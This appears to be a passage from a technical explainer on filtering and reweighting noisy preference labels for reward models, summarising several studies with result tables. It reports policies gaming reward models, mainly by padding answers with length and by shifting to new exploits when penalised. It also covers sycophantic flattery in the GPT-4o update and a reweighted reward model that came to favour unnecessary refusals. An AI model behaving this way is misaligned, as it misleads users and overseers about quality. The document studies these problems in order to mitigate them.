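A more moderate selection worked well on real labels. In Zhang and colleagues' test on HH, the half that a reward model fitted best, with the lowest average loss, led to a better policy than the full dataset. They also tested the half with the highest average loss and the half whose loss varied most. The halves overlap, because a pair can have a loss that is both high and variable. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with reference responses:

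| Pairs used for the reward model | Wins, helpful prompts | Wins, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-loss half | 40.7% | 64.3% |
| All | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| Highest-loss half | 20.3% | 34.0% |
| Most variable half | 25.3% | 23.3% |

The study did not compare the selected half with a random half. Randomly deleting data usually reduces quality somewhat, so the selected half beating the full dataset is fairly good evidence that the selection helped. But halving the data also halves the number of training updates, so if the reward model was overfitting the full dataset, a random half might have helped too.

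Some high-loss pairs are obviously mislabelled. In one, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery, and the chosen response explains how to break in while the rejected one declines to advise. Other pairs are less clear. In one, a new cat owner asks what to buy, and the chosen response is "What do you want to know?", while the rejected one lists food and warmth before asking its own questions. An annotator could sincerely prefer the short question. Flipping both labels would correct the first pair but might override a real preference in the second, so it helps to have people read a sample of the flagged pairs before flipping them all.

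### Two reward models that check each other

Ranking with ten models happens before training. A cheaper option is to filter during training, by skipping the pairs in each batch that have the highest loss. A model that filters by its own loss has an obvious weakness, however. If it has already learned an error, it assigns a low loss to pairs that contain the same error, keeps them and learns the error more firmly. Collaborative Reward Modeling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses two models to reduce this problem:

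1. Before each pass through the data, sort the pairs from the largest score gap to the smallest, so that both models start with the easy ones.
2. In each batch, have each model select the pairs on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Train each model on the pairs that the other selected.
4. After the last pass, keep the model that performs better on held-out pairs and discard the other.

The main setting is the share of pairs to skip. The researchers skipped 20 percent of each batch on the original data and on data with 20 percent of the labels flipped, and 30 percent on data with 40 percent flipped. They suggest estimating the noise by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5 percent of the pairs.

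They also tested the parts of the method separately. These are the accuracies on RewardBench of reward models with 3 billion parameters, trained on HH:

| Method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Sorting, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model filters by its own loss | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models filter for each other, no sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
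| Full method | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

On the original data, sorting the pairs without removing any accounts for 7 of the 11 points gained. A model that filters by its own loss does worse than one that only sorts. Having two models filter for each other adds about 3 to 4 points, which is useful but much smaller than the total gain.

The method's effect also varied widely between subjects. On the original HH data, it raised accuracy on reasoning from 63.6 to 82.3 percent, but accuracy on safety rose only from 82.5 to 84.1 percent and accuracy on easy chat did not change. With 40 percent of HH labels flipped, the method lowered safety accuracy from 71.2 to 68.9 percent. On UltraFeedback without flips, it raised overall accuracy from 71.8 to 74.6 percent but lowered safety accuracy from 68.7 to 56.3 percent. With 20 percent of UltraFeedback labels flipped, safety accuracy was 57.3 percent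 with the method and 76.5 percent with ordinary training. The UltraFeedback comparison at 40 percent flips is unusable because the figures for ordinary training are identical to those for HH without flips, apparently through a copying error. On the curated Skywork dataset, the method improved safety accuracy at every noise level. A developer who filters data for safety training should therefore check the safety results separately.

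Training two 3-billion-parameter models this way takes 2.6 times as much computation, twice as much memory and 2.2 times as long as training one. The result scored 77.2 percent on RewardBench, compared with 73.0 percent for a single 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that took about as much computation to train. In a separate test with Llama models, combining the scores of two independently trained models reached only 68.8 percent.

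The researchers also used the selected reward model to train policies for dialogue and summarization with PPO and a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the final policies' responses better than those of policies trained against other reward models. As with the flipped and smoothed labels, this evidence covers only the end of training.

DPO has no separate reward model, but a developer can filter the pairs in the same way by training two policies that select pairs for each other. On HH's harmless prompts, counting a tie as half a win, one of the two policies won 78.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 71.0 percent for ordinary DPO. The figures were 78.0 and 69.5 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, and 77.0 and 76.0 percent with 40 percent flipped. Ordinary DPO appeared to do better with 40 percent of labels flipped than with the original labels, a sign that these comparisons are imprecise.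 Its score rose because it tied many more comparisons, although it won fewer outright.

### Leaving labels out with partial optimal transport

The methods so far judge each pair by its loss or score gap. SelectiveRM, which *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduces, also considers whether a label fits those of similar responses. It works on single responses labelled good or bad, not on pairs. Each training step has five parts:

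1. A fixed language model turns every prompt and response in the batch into a vector.
2. The reward model predicts the label of every response.
3. The algorithm calculates a cost for matching each recorded label to each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two responses' vectors plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of matches that covers only a share κ of the labels. Optimal transport is the mathematical name for this kind of matching problem.
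5. The reward model trains on the matches, and unmatched labels have no effect.

Suppose a batch contains many refusals marked as good and one polite refusal that an annotator marked as bad by mistake. Once the model predicts "good" for refusals, matching the mistaken label to its own response gives a large loss. Matching it to a response the model predicts is bad gives a large distance, because that response has different content. If κ = 0.8, the solver can leave a fifth of the labels unmatched, and the mistaken label is likely to be among them.

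The researchers set κ to one minus Cleanlab's noise estimate. On HH, the method would therefore discard 39 percent of the labels, which is probably too many.

The researchers tested SelectiveRM by flipping labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF and comparing predictions with the original labels of a test set. With 20 percent of labels flipped in each direction, mean squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Of 17 methods, including several that correct labels or filter by loss, SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three datasets. It worked best when κ was close to the true share of unflipped labels, which the researchers knew because they had flipped the labels themselves.

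Leaving labels out reduced the error more than comparing similar responses did. When the cost excluded the distance between responses, the error on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.062, which preserved most of the improvement. This is puzzling because, if the cost contains only the loss, nothing in the published formula connects a label to its own response, and a reward model could not learn which responses are good. The code presumably keeps some connection that the formula omits, so a team should check the code before building on this variant.

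The method needs little compute in these experiments because the language model stays fixed and only a small network on top of it is trained. Performance improved up to a batch size of 512, which requires computing about 262,000 matching costs per batch. The researchers warn that solving the matching problem could become computationally demanding in very large training runs.

They also trained policies with GRPO against the resulting reward models and had another language model judge the safety of the responses. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7 to 74.5 percent on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, and from 21.7 to 26.8 percent on prompts designed to elicit toxic text. With 2,000 test prompts, the HarmBench difference could be due to chance. The researchers limited each run to 20 steps to prevent overoptimization, so the experiment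 shows that the reward model gives a somewhat better signal early in training, but not whether it remains reliable under longer optimization.

### Correcting the loss with a few trusted labels

Every filter discards some correct labels. If a team knows the error rate, it can keep all the pairs and adjust the loss so that the errors cancel on average. For preference pairs that all have the same chance ε of being wrong, the corrected loss is:

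[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong (ε = 0.25) and a reward model scores the better response 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is 1.5 × 0.31 − 0.5 × 1.31 = −0.19 for a right label and 1.5 × 1.31 − 0.5 × 0.31 = 1.81 for a wrong one. The average corrected loss is therefore 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data.

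The correction also gives each label more influence, including the wrong ones. At ε = 0.4 the multipliers grow from 1.5 and 0.5 to 3 and 2. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, so a large network can keep reducing it by memorizing labels and widening their gaps. This may explain why the correction failed under heavy noise in Zhang and colleagues' tests on HH. It raised RewardBench accuracy from 66.5 to 74.0 percent with no labels flipped, but lowered it from 64.4 to 62.8 percent with 40 percent flipped. Smoothing all the labels did even worse at that noise level, with 57.2 percent accuracy.

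A single error rate is also unrealistic. CleanRM instead estimates two rates for each response, using trusted labels for 5 percent of the data in Pan and colleagues' experiments. With μ as the chance that annotators mark a good response as bad and ν as the chance of the reverse, a recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, becomes:

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a label of "good" becomes 1.17 and a label of "bad" becomes −0.5. Neither value is a possible true label, but on average they equal the true label. A good response receives 1.17 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise, which averages to 1, and a bad response averages to 0. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss like the one above, with μ and ν in place of ε.

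The researchers created noise that varied from response to response and measured how much of the variation in the test labels each reward model explained. A negative value means predicting the average label for every response would have been more accurate.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Correction with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
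| SelectiveRM, no trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM, 5% trusted labels | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Correcting labels with a single rate did worse than leaving doubtful labels out, so the benefit depends on estimating the rate for each response. CleanRM also doesn't lead on every measure. Its mean absolute error on HelpSteer was 0.163, worse than SelectiveRM's 0.119.

Trusted labels are the main cost. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60 percent of the reserved labels, or 3 percent of the data. The researchers used original labels they had left unflipped, but a developer would have to pay experts for trusted labels. The comparison also omits two simple alternatives, which are training a reward model on the trusted labels alone and using the same number of labels on the most suspicious items. Both are worth trying before buying several thousand expert labels.

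When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO, 66.5 percent of its responses on HarmBench were safe with ordinary reward model training, 72.7 percent with SelectiveRM and 79.4 percent with CleanRM. On the toxicity prompts, the figures were 28.7, 43.2 and 51.5 percent. These differences are too large to be due to chance on tests of this size, but the GRPO runs again stopped after 20 steps.

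A team can approximate CleanRM for preference pairs by using trusted labels to estimate a separate error rate for each preference-strength group. If 8 percent of the labels in one group are wrong, the multipliers in the corrected loss are about 1.1 and 0.1, so the correction is mild and safe. If 60 percent are wrong in another group, the team would first flip every label in it, which leaves 40 percent wrong and requires multipliers of 3 and 2. Each label in that group carries only 4 percent as much information as a clean one, so deleting the group loses very little information.

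### Starting from a curated dataset

A developer who doesn't need to keep a particular dataset can start from one that is already curated. The first Skywork-Reward dataset has 80,000 pairs, selected and filtered from public preference data to target particular skills and subjects. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary reward model trained on it scored about 17 points higher on RewardBench than one trained on HH, which has 161,000 pairs.

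This comparison doesn't measure the effect of filtering, because the two datasets contain different prompts and responses, and a model trained on a collection built around certain skills will do well on a benchmark that tests them. The gain from further filtering is a better indication. Collaborative Reward Modeling added 11.1 points on HH but only 2.3 on Skywork. That fits the idea that Skywork's curators had already removed many of the errors, although a model that starts at 84 percent also has less room to improve.

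Large-scale curation usually combines human labels with judgements from language models, because people can check only a small part of the data. Even the 5 percent sample that Zhang and colleagues recommend would require about 8,000 human judgements for HH. A sensible division is to have people label a random sample, measure how often the language model is wrong on each subject in that sample, and let the model relabel only the subjects where it is reliable.

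### Which methods researchers have tested on a policy

None of these studies plots gold reward against KL divergence for its own method. Zhang and colleagues come closest by plotting gold reward over training steps for a clean and a noisy reward model, but their plot doesn't include their filter.

| Method | Errors in the data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model accuracy only** | | |
| Training on separate tenths by preference strength | Real | Accuracy on validation labels |
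| Sorting pairs without filtering | Real, and real plus flips | RewardBench |
| Filtering by one model's own loss | Real, and real plus flips | RewardBench |
| **Policy optimization** | | |
| Flipping or smoothing low-strength pairs | Real | PPO; KL curve over training steps and final comparisons |
| Keeping the lowest-loss half | Real | PPO; final win rates |
| Collaborative Reward Modeling | Real, and real plus flips | PPO and DPO; final win rates |
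| SelectiveRM | Artificial | GRPO for 20 steps; final safety scores |
| CleanRM | Artificial | GRPO for 20 steps; final safety scores |

For a developer with real preference pairs, the evidence is strongest for keeping the lowest-loss pairs and for Collaborative Reward Modeling, because both methods improved a policy trained on data with human errors. Flipping the flagged pairs is reasonable if a check shows that well over 60 percent of them are mislabelled. SelectiveRM and CleanRM gave the largest improvements on safety tests, but nobody has shown that they work on human comparisons.

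### Choosing how much to remove

The most natural rule is to remove as many pairs as are wrong. It worked for SelectiveRM, but Zhang and colleagues' results on HH do not support it. Their RewardBench accuracy varied with the share of pairs skipped:

| Share skipped | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| 20% | 77.6% | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| 30% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
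| 40% | 76.1% | 71.5% | 69.8% |

With 40 percent of labels flipped, skipping 40 percent of pairs was 4.6 points worse than skipping 30 percent. With 20 percent flipped, skipping anywhere from 10 to 30 percent of pairs gave similar results. This is close to the 20 to 30 percent that worked best in *Clean First, Align Later*.

The arithmetic from the start of this section gives a rule for individual pairs. If R labels are right and W are wrong, the equivalent number of clean pairs is (R − W)² / (R + W). Removing a pair increases this number if the probability that its label is wrong exceeds (1 + 2ε)/4, where ε is the error rate of the remaining data. This cut-off is 37.5 percent at ε = 0.25 and 28.5 percent at ε = 0.07, so removing a pair can help even when its label is more likely right than wrong. To apply the rule, a team can rank the pairs from most to least suspect, have trusted annotators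 check about 200 from each tenth in turn, and stop deleting where the share of errors falls below the cut-off.

This rule treats all correct pairs as interchangeable, so it can't account for the loss of the only pairs on a rare subject. Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't settle the question either, because it is a poor guide to what happens under optimization. The reliable way to choose a threshold is to train on several versions of the data and measure exploitation directly:

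1. Rank the pairs once, then make versions of the dataset without the most suspicious 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent.
2. For each version, make a control by deleting the same number of pairs at random from the full dataset.
3. Train reward models on all nine datasets, including the original, with the same settings and at least three random seeds each.
4. Draw about 1,000 responses to each of 300 prompts from the starting policy, and score them with the gold standard. Every reward model can then choose from the same responses, so the team pays for them only once.
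5. Plot gold reward against KL divergence for each reward model, and compare the peak KL and the peak gold reward with those of the control.
6. Repeat the comparison with reinforcement learning for the best version, its control and the original dataset, since best-of-n with 1,000 responses reaches only 5.9 nats.

The random control separates the effect of removing bad pairs from the effect of having fewer pairs. If the filtered version and its control beat the full dataset by the same amount, the filter did no better than random removal, and the gain probably comes from less overfitting. If gold reward peaks at a higher KL but a lower value in the filtered version than in its control, the policy can move further before gold reward falls but gains less, which is rarely what a developer wants. A difference smaller than the spread between random seeds is not a reason to prefer either version.

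A second control helps when the filter removes more pairs on some subjects than on others. The team deletes pairs at random within each subject until the mix of subjects matches that of the filtered version. If the filtered version beats the first control but not this one, the benefit came from changing the mix, and the team could achieve it more simply. For reweighting, the equivalent control assigns the same weights to pairs at random. Flipping flagged labels is better compared with deleting the same pairs than with flipping random labels, which would be an unfair control because it adds errors.

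The gold standard must be independent of the filter. If the same language model flags the pairs and judges the responses, the filtered version will tend to win because both steps reflect the same biases. The team should also choose the threshold on one set of prompts and report the result on another, because the best of several noisy results will look better than it is.

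## Where filtering fails to prevent exploitation

Filters tend to keep any bias that most annotators share, because the biased labels agree with one another and with models trained on them.

Removing random errors can strengthen such a bias. Suppose annotators value quality but also treat every extra 100 tokens (word fragments) as worth half a reward point. Response A is one point better than response B but 300 tokens shorter. To annotators, A's net advantage is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points, so they choose B 62 percent of the time. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, B's share falls to 56 percent, and the fitted reward model scores B about 0.25 points above A. A perfect filter that removes every flipped label restores the 62 percent and widens B's lead to 0.5 points, so the reward model favours the worse response more strongly than it did before filtering.

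Filtering can still be worth doing because it restores the part of the reward model's score that reflects quality. But a policy can add 300 tokens to an answer far more easily than it can make the answer a point better, so optimization will tend to make answers longer rather than better.

### Balancing a dataset by length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) studied this bias in three datasets of helpfulness preferences, using 7-billion-parameter language models. People labelled the pairs in WebGPT. Stack's labels come from upvotes on technical questions, and a language model generated RLCD's pairs from instructions to write a good or a bad answer.

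| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The reward models strongly favoured longer responses, although the preference labels favoured them only mildly. PPO then raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the gain in proxy reward came from length, the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training. In this comparison, only 2 percent of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack.

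They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored a response only by how close it came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent for the policy trained with the learned reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers, so the result casts doubt on the evaluation as well as the reward model.

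Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by deleting pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost at every length difference. This worked best on Stack, where the correlation between length and reward disappeared. The new policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's, yet won 57 percent of comparisons with those of the policy trained on the original data. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so it learned very little from the remaining pairs. On RLCD the bias hardly changed. This may be because balancing length doesn't balance features that usually accompany it, such as extra detail, which a reward model can learn to favour.

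Adding preference pairs to the training data reduced the correlation between reward and length without lowering accuracy. In each new pair, the preferred response had lost its original comparison, and the rejected response had won a comparison for a different prompt. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets. This probably helped because losing responses tend to be shorter than winning ones, so the new pairs often favoured the shorter text. But the policy trained on the enlarged RLCD data wrote 112 tokens on average, compared with 94 for the ordinary PPO policy, even though its reward model was less biased on the test responses.

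Many noise filters rely on a model's confidence, which can make length bias worse. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for each preference pair during training and found that most gaps stayed near zero. Where the gap was large, the reward model tended to score the longer answer higher, even when the annotator had rejected it. A filter that deletes these disagreements as mislabelled would mostly delete cases in which people preferred the shorter answer.

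For example, the longer response might win 60 percent of 10,000 pairs. Suppose a filter deletes the 1,000 pairs that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and the annotator chose the shorter response in 800 of them. The longer response then wins 5,800 of the remaining 9,000 pairs, or 64 percent. The filter has removed some of the best evidence against the bias, and accuracy on similarly filtered test pairs would probably rise.

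### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is harder to correct than length because it can't be measured with a simple count. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and described the case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

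Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably added to the problem because it can favour agreeable answers.

A noise filter would have had little to remove here, because someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up usually does so on purpose, and other users will often agree. The rating accurately records that the user liked the answer, but the developer wanted to know whether the answer was good.

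OpenAI's usual tests did not stop the release either. The offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the shift came from the ratings.

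### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who knows about a bias can target it directly, for example by penalizing length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this may shift the optimization to a related feature.

The effect follows from the way a KL penalty works. Imagine that a reward model gives a weight of w₁ to length and w₂ to a confident tone. In the starting policy's responses, both features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. With a KL penalty of strength β, optimization shifts the average confidence by:

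(w₂ + ρw₁) / β

Confidence therefore depends partly on the weight of length. With w₂ = 0.5 and β = 1, removing a length weight of 1 has these effects:

| Correlation between length and confidence (ρ) | Shift in confidence before | Shift in confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the first row, long answers tend to contain more caveats, so the reward for length had been limiting overconfidence. Removing that reward makes the shift towards confidence five times as large, although the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed. In the last row, the same correction reduces both biases. An auditor could not distinguish the two cases by inspecting the reward model, because the difference is in the starting policy.

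Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects it, even if the test includes every response's true reward. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test set stay the same, and changing only the starting policy produces each outcome. They also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the policies optimized before and after the correction, as long as the comparison covers true reward and the other biased features.

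They also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, with no length penalty and with two strengths of penalty. Each setting had four runs. The strongest penalty had the following effects:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence that the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
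| Chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have considered the length penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty likely caused the change. It is less clear that the policy moved to a second blind spot in the reward model, because a length penalty directly discourages caveats, which use tokens, and shorter answers may leave less room to recall a fact. These explanations call for different remedies, although the result is much the same for a developer.

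Length and sycophancy may also be connected. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. A preference for short answers could therefore favour sycophantic ones, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

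They also applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across all responses together, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But optimization compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before. When these models chose the best of several responses, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

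Their experiments changed the reward rather than the preference pairs, but a filter that makes a reward model rely less on length raises the same problem. The filter's developer should therefore also measure confidence and sycophancy in the optimized policy. The researchers recommend taking these measurements with at least two different starting policies.

### Reweighting pairs by their effect on the reward model

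A more precise correction might avoid some of these side effects. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) weights each preference pair by its effect on the reward model's benchmark performance, so the developer doesn't have to identify which feature of the text causes the bias.

Their benchmark, RM-Bench, has three levels of difficulty. In its easy pairs the correct response is longer or has more formatting, in its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the incorrect response is longer or has more formatting. A reward model that relies on style does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. The method works as follows:

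1. Train a reward model on the original data.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of the trained model.
3. For each training pair, measure whether its loss rises and falls together with the loss on each level of the benchmark. This shows how the benchmark loss would respond if the pair had more weight, a quantity the researchers call its susceptibility.
4. Calculate the set of weights that should lower the loss on hard pairs and raise it on easy ones.
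5. Train a new reward model with these weights. Where a weight is negative, swap the two responses and use its absolute value.

With 74,508 pairs from the Skywork dataset and a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent. The average of all three levels hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Weights based on length alone did much worse, so the method was doing more than finding long responses.

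But as a side effect, the reward model began to favour unnecessary refusals. RM-Bench includes prompts that sound risky but deserve an answer, and accuracy on the easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27 percent had their labels swapped. Returning all 2,112 to a weight of 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on the hard pairs.

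A more detailed version of the method set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and the two kinds of safety prompt. It nearly eliminated the loss on answerable safety prompts. However, the gain on hard pairs shrank from 14.2 to 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points. The detailed version also reversed 18 percent of the dataset's labels, compared with 5 percent for the simpler version.

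The method is therefore only a partial reply to Lamparth and colleagues. It can correct for several subjects at once, and because each weight belongs to a particular pair, a developer can trace a side effect to its source. But the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the improvement, and they used RewardBench 2 to help choose the settings. They did not train a policy. Given the argument about fixed test sets, these results can't show whether the bias is gone or will reappear in another form under optimization.

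Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The weights worked on smaller and larger models from the same family, but helped a model from another family much less, adding only 2.8 points on its hard pairs. A developer could therefore compute the weights on a small model if the final reward model is closely related.

### What filters remove along with the errors

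Those 2,112 pairs made up less than 3 percent of the dataset, yet reducing their influence caused most of the damage on one kind of prompt. Ordinary filters can cause similar damage because pairs on a rare subject often look like errors. A model that has seen few such pairs predicts their labels poorly, so they have a high loss.

A filter might remove 18 percent of a dataset's 9,500 pairs on common subjects but half of its 500 pairs on self-harm. The dataset would shrink by only about a fifth, but the reward model would have just 250 pairs on the subject where its mistakes may matter most. Collaborative Reward Modeling, which raised overall accuracy but sometimes lowered safety accuracy, may have had this problem, though the paper does not trace the loss to particular pairs.

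The simplest safeguard is to set the filter's threshold separately for each subject and have people review the flagged pairs in rare subjects. If a subject has 500 pairs and the filter flags 50 percent of them, people need to review only 250.

#### Minority preferences

Filters also tend to remove the preferences of smaller groups. Suppose 90 percent of annotators belong to a group that prefers response A to response B nine times out of ten, and the other 10 percent belong to a group that prefers B eight times out of ten. In 1,000 labels, the larger group chooses B 90 times and the smaller group 80 times. A reward model without information about the annotators predicts A with a probability of 83 percent, so all 170 labels for B look suspicious. Deleting them removes 10 percent of the larger group's labels and 80 percent of the smaller group's. The remaining labels all favor A, even though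 the annotators disagreed.

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement between a general reward model and a country's annotators as useful information for adapting the model to that country's preferences. They discarded the pairs on which the model already agreed with the annotators and kept the ones a noise filter would flag as most suspicious. They then gave less weight to the strongest disagreements, because these are more likely to be errors or extreme views. If the model scores the annotator's choice 1 point below the alternative, the pair's weight is e⁻¹, or 0.37. At 3 points below, it is 0.05.

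They tested the method on seven countries in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people around the world. The table gives average accuracy on test pairs from each country, for two general reward models:

| Training pairs | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All pairs from the country | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Only disagreements | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Only disagreements, weighted | 62.7% | 61.4% |
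| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |

Keeping only the disagreements brought accuracy below chance. This makes sense because the general model is always wrong in such data, so the new model learns to contradict the general model even where people in the country share the common view. Weighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the combined method beat training on all pairs only for OpenAssistant, by just 0.6 points. With tuned settings, the gain for OpenAssistant was 1.3 points, while Tülu 3 still did worse than with all pairs.

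Oh and colleagues also compared their filter with a random selection of the same size, using weights in both cases. For OpenAssistant, accuracy was 63.7 percent with the filter and 60.3 percent with the random selection, so the disagreements contain information about the country's preferences. They acknowledge that neither the filter nor the weights can separate sincere minority views from mistakes. They also tested only reward models, so we don't know whether keeping these pairs makes a policy harder or easier to exploit.

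For a safety dataset, the better approach is to record annotators' groups or identities where privacy allows and check how often the filter removes each group's labels. A group with a high removal rate may have misunderstood the instructions, or it may hold a different view of what is harmful. People have to decide which explanation is correct, because the reward model's loss is the same in both cases.

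#### Shared blind spots

A filter can have the same blind spots as the reward model it is supposed to improve. This is likely when both were trained on the same labels, and quite possible when the filter is a language model that is biased toward long, confident answers.

A developer can test for a shared blind spot by writing pairs in which the suspected feature conflicts with quality, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and measuring how many the filter gets wrong. This only works for biases that someone has already thought of. To find others, the developer has to optimize a policy and read its outputs.

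### Penalizing exploits as they appear

Baldo and colleagues built this search into training. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties for the exploits that the policy discovers:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses and their proxy rewards. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour.
2. It describes a new flaw as a penalty, such as asking the patient several questions at once. It must find the flaw in responses to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects penalties that repeat existing ones.
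3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the current list. Each match lowers the response's reward by 0.5.
4. The system drops a penalty once the policy's sampled responses no longer trigger it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps, with and without these penalties, on counselling and short stories. They used benchmarks graded by language models to estimate true quality, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories:

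| | Reward model only | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, peak | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, end | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, peak | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, end | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline from 0.32 to 0.12 points in counselling and from 4.1 to 1.6 points in stories. They slowed exploitation but did not stop it. The policy with penalties also finished with a lower proxy reward, so a developer choosing between the two policies by proxy reward would have picked the worse one.

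At the end of training with the reward model alone, more than 90 percent of counselling replies contained at least one of the 20 flaws that Dynalize had found, and the average reply contained more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. In one example, a patient says that their irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained without penalties responds with several paragraphs and a choice of three exercises. The policy trained with penalties responds with a question about what the patient did, said or felt as the irritation grew.

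About half of the improvement in counselling came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated formulas. Scores on the other four improved much less. This is consistent with the penalties, many of which target wordiness or formulaic phrasing. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the main results, but two other language models also graded the counselling conversations, and their grades showed even larger differences at the end. A more important limitation is that the counselling comparison used only one run with penalties and one without.

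The list of penalties also suggests that the policy kept changing its exploits. Dynalize added its first counselling penalty at step 5 and its last at step 187. Five of the 20 penalties concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. The policy may have found a new variation each time a penalty blocked the previous one, as bias substitution predicts, or the language model may have described much the same behaviour in several ways.

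#### Retraining on the exploits

The researchers retrained the counselling reward model using the flaws and responses that Dynalize had collected, but the policy exploited the new model too, mostly in new ways. The policy did better when the researchers added evolving penalties.

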